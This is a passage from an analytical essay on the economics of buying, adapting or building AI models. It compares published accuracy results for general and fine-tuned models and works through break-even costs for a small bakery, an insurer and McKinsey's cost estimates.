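For text, the evidence for this objection is strong. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of work task. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings and judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which would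 put success at nearly 80% now if the trend has held. Three of the researchers also worked on the 2024 image study, so the two studies don't come from rival groups defending their own methods.

The running costs are tiny. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the best models got 82.5% of tasks right for less than 25 cents each, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports that ranking 30 to 70 research proposals costs 346 to 823 times as much with human reviewers as with a language model.

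That ratio leaves out the cost of setting up the system. Reviewing 70 proposals costs about $3,840 with people and $11 with the model. If a developer needs a week to build and test the process, at a cost of $4,620, the savings don't cover the set-up until the second round. A facility that ranks proposals only once should probably keep its reviewers.

The case for general models is weaker for images, but improving. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) found that general models scored below 2% on some difficult medical images without further training, though those models are now old. In *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a general model scored 59.8% at outlining apples in orchard photographs, while a fine-tuned one scored 72.2%. The smallest fine-tuned model was also 55 times faster than the general one.

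Factory inspection is closer to the tasks in the MIT studies. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a product was defective 70.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary people and 95.2% for experts. Chen and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's accuracy from 73.1% to 78.9% without training it, by having it look closely at up to 16 more parts of each picture. This avoids the fixed cost of training but raises the cost per image, which suits a firm with few images.

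Newer models may have narrowed the gap. On 24 kinds of visual puzzle in *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% without special training, and 80.6% on versions outside the usual range. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Solving puzzles is different from spotting scratched screws, but such large differences between current models justify testing several before paying for a custom one.

Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons in 2024 to doubt that general models would replace specialised ones. The first was that progress might slow, but it hasn't for language. The second was that a general model can't know things that only one firm knows. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. The second reason is stronger, at least for knowledge that doesn't fit into a request to the model.

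### What remains after the training cost is gone

Suppose the small bakery rents a general model. It has no developer, so it hires a contractor for one week to set the system up and one week a year to maintain it. At the consultants' rate used earlier, a week costs $11,088, and the five-year cost is about $61,000. That is 98% less than the full custom project, but the bakery still barely breaks even, and only if the bakers spend almost no time checking ingredients. If they still spend half the old time on it, a bakery needs about ten bakers to break even, twice as many as before.

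The same calculation for the insurer shows which costs now matter most. The cost of staff time per letter falls from $5 to $2 and the tokens cost 3.7 cents, which leaves a saving of $2.96. Each row of the table after the first changes only the listed item and keeps everything else as in the first row.

| Insurer's system | Letters a day needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Bare-bones engineering, 90% accuracy, 3-minute checks | 215 |
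| Free tokens | 212 |
| Full custom engineering | 852 |
| Two months to build, then 10% of a developer's time | 43 |
| 70% accuracy | 324 |
| 6-minute checks | 435 |
| No checks, and clerks redo misrouted letters later | 143 |

Free tokens make almost no difference. Cheaper engineering makes the biggest one, so the objection is right that a fall in fixed costs brings in much smaller users. But doubling the time per check doubles the volume needed, and no improvement in the price of models can offset that. (The last row leaves out any harm that a misrouted letter does before somebody notices.)

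Checking also limits what the text results are worth. With a 70% success rate, somebody still has to check every answer to find the 30% that are wrong. If checking takes as large a share of the time as it does for the insurer, the firm saves 40% of the work. Even a model that was always right would save only 70% until the firm trusted it enough to stop checking every answer.

### Buying, adapting or building

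McKinsey's *Estimated total cost of ownership for different archetypes* gives costs for the three routes to generative AI. Buying includes putting a chatbot on top of a vendor's model, and building means training a new general model. The last two columns add the five-year present value and the number of clerks, at $60,000 a year each, whose work the system would have to save to pay for itself.

| Route | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Five-year cost | Clerks |
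|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | $0.5–2 million | $0.5 million | $2.8–4.3 million | 10–16 |
| Adapting | $2–10 million | $0.5–1 million | $4.3–14.5 million | 16–53 |
| Building | $5–200 million | $1–5 million | $9.5–223 million | 35–817 |

These are a consultancy's estimates from mid-2023, and parts of them are badly out of date. McKinsey allows about $200,000 a year for a chatbot that handles 1,000 conversations a day at 10,000 tokens each. Even at Opus 5.5's output price for every token, the total would be $73,000 a year. McKinsey also assigns eight people to the chatbot for nine months, which may be too many for a small project. Boston Scientific adapted its stent-inspection models for about $50,000, a fortieth of McKinsey's lowest estimate for adapting a model.

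The order of the three routes is still useful. The insurer's model saves the time of about 12.5 clerks, so on McKinsey's figures the insurer could afford to buy a model at the low end of the range but not to adapt one. At current prices it could probably afford either, and the choice depends on how much more accurate an adapted model would be.

Each additional percentage point of accuracy saves the insurer $12,500 a year in misrouted letters. If fine-tuning costs about as much as the $31,882 update priced earlier, and the insurer repeats it every year, the fine-tuned model has to be at least 2.6 points more accurate than the rented one to break even. At 100 letters a day instead of 1,000, it would have to be 26 points more accurate, which is impossible if the rented model is already right 90% of the time. A small firm should therefore rent a model and put its effort into better instructions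 and a good test set.

Adapting an existing model makes more sense for images, where fine-tuned models can still perform much better, and for firms with enough volume to benefit. A factory that inspects millions of parts a year also gains from a small model that runs quickly on cheap hardware. Training a small classifier from scratch can be reasonable if the firm already has clean labels and people to maintain it. Training a new general model makes sense only for a company that can sell it to many others or that uses it as much as a whole industry would.
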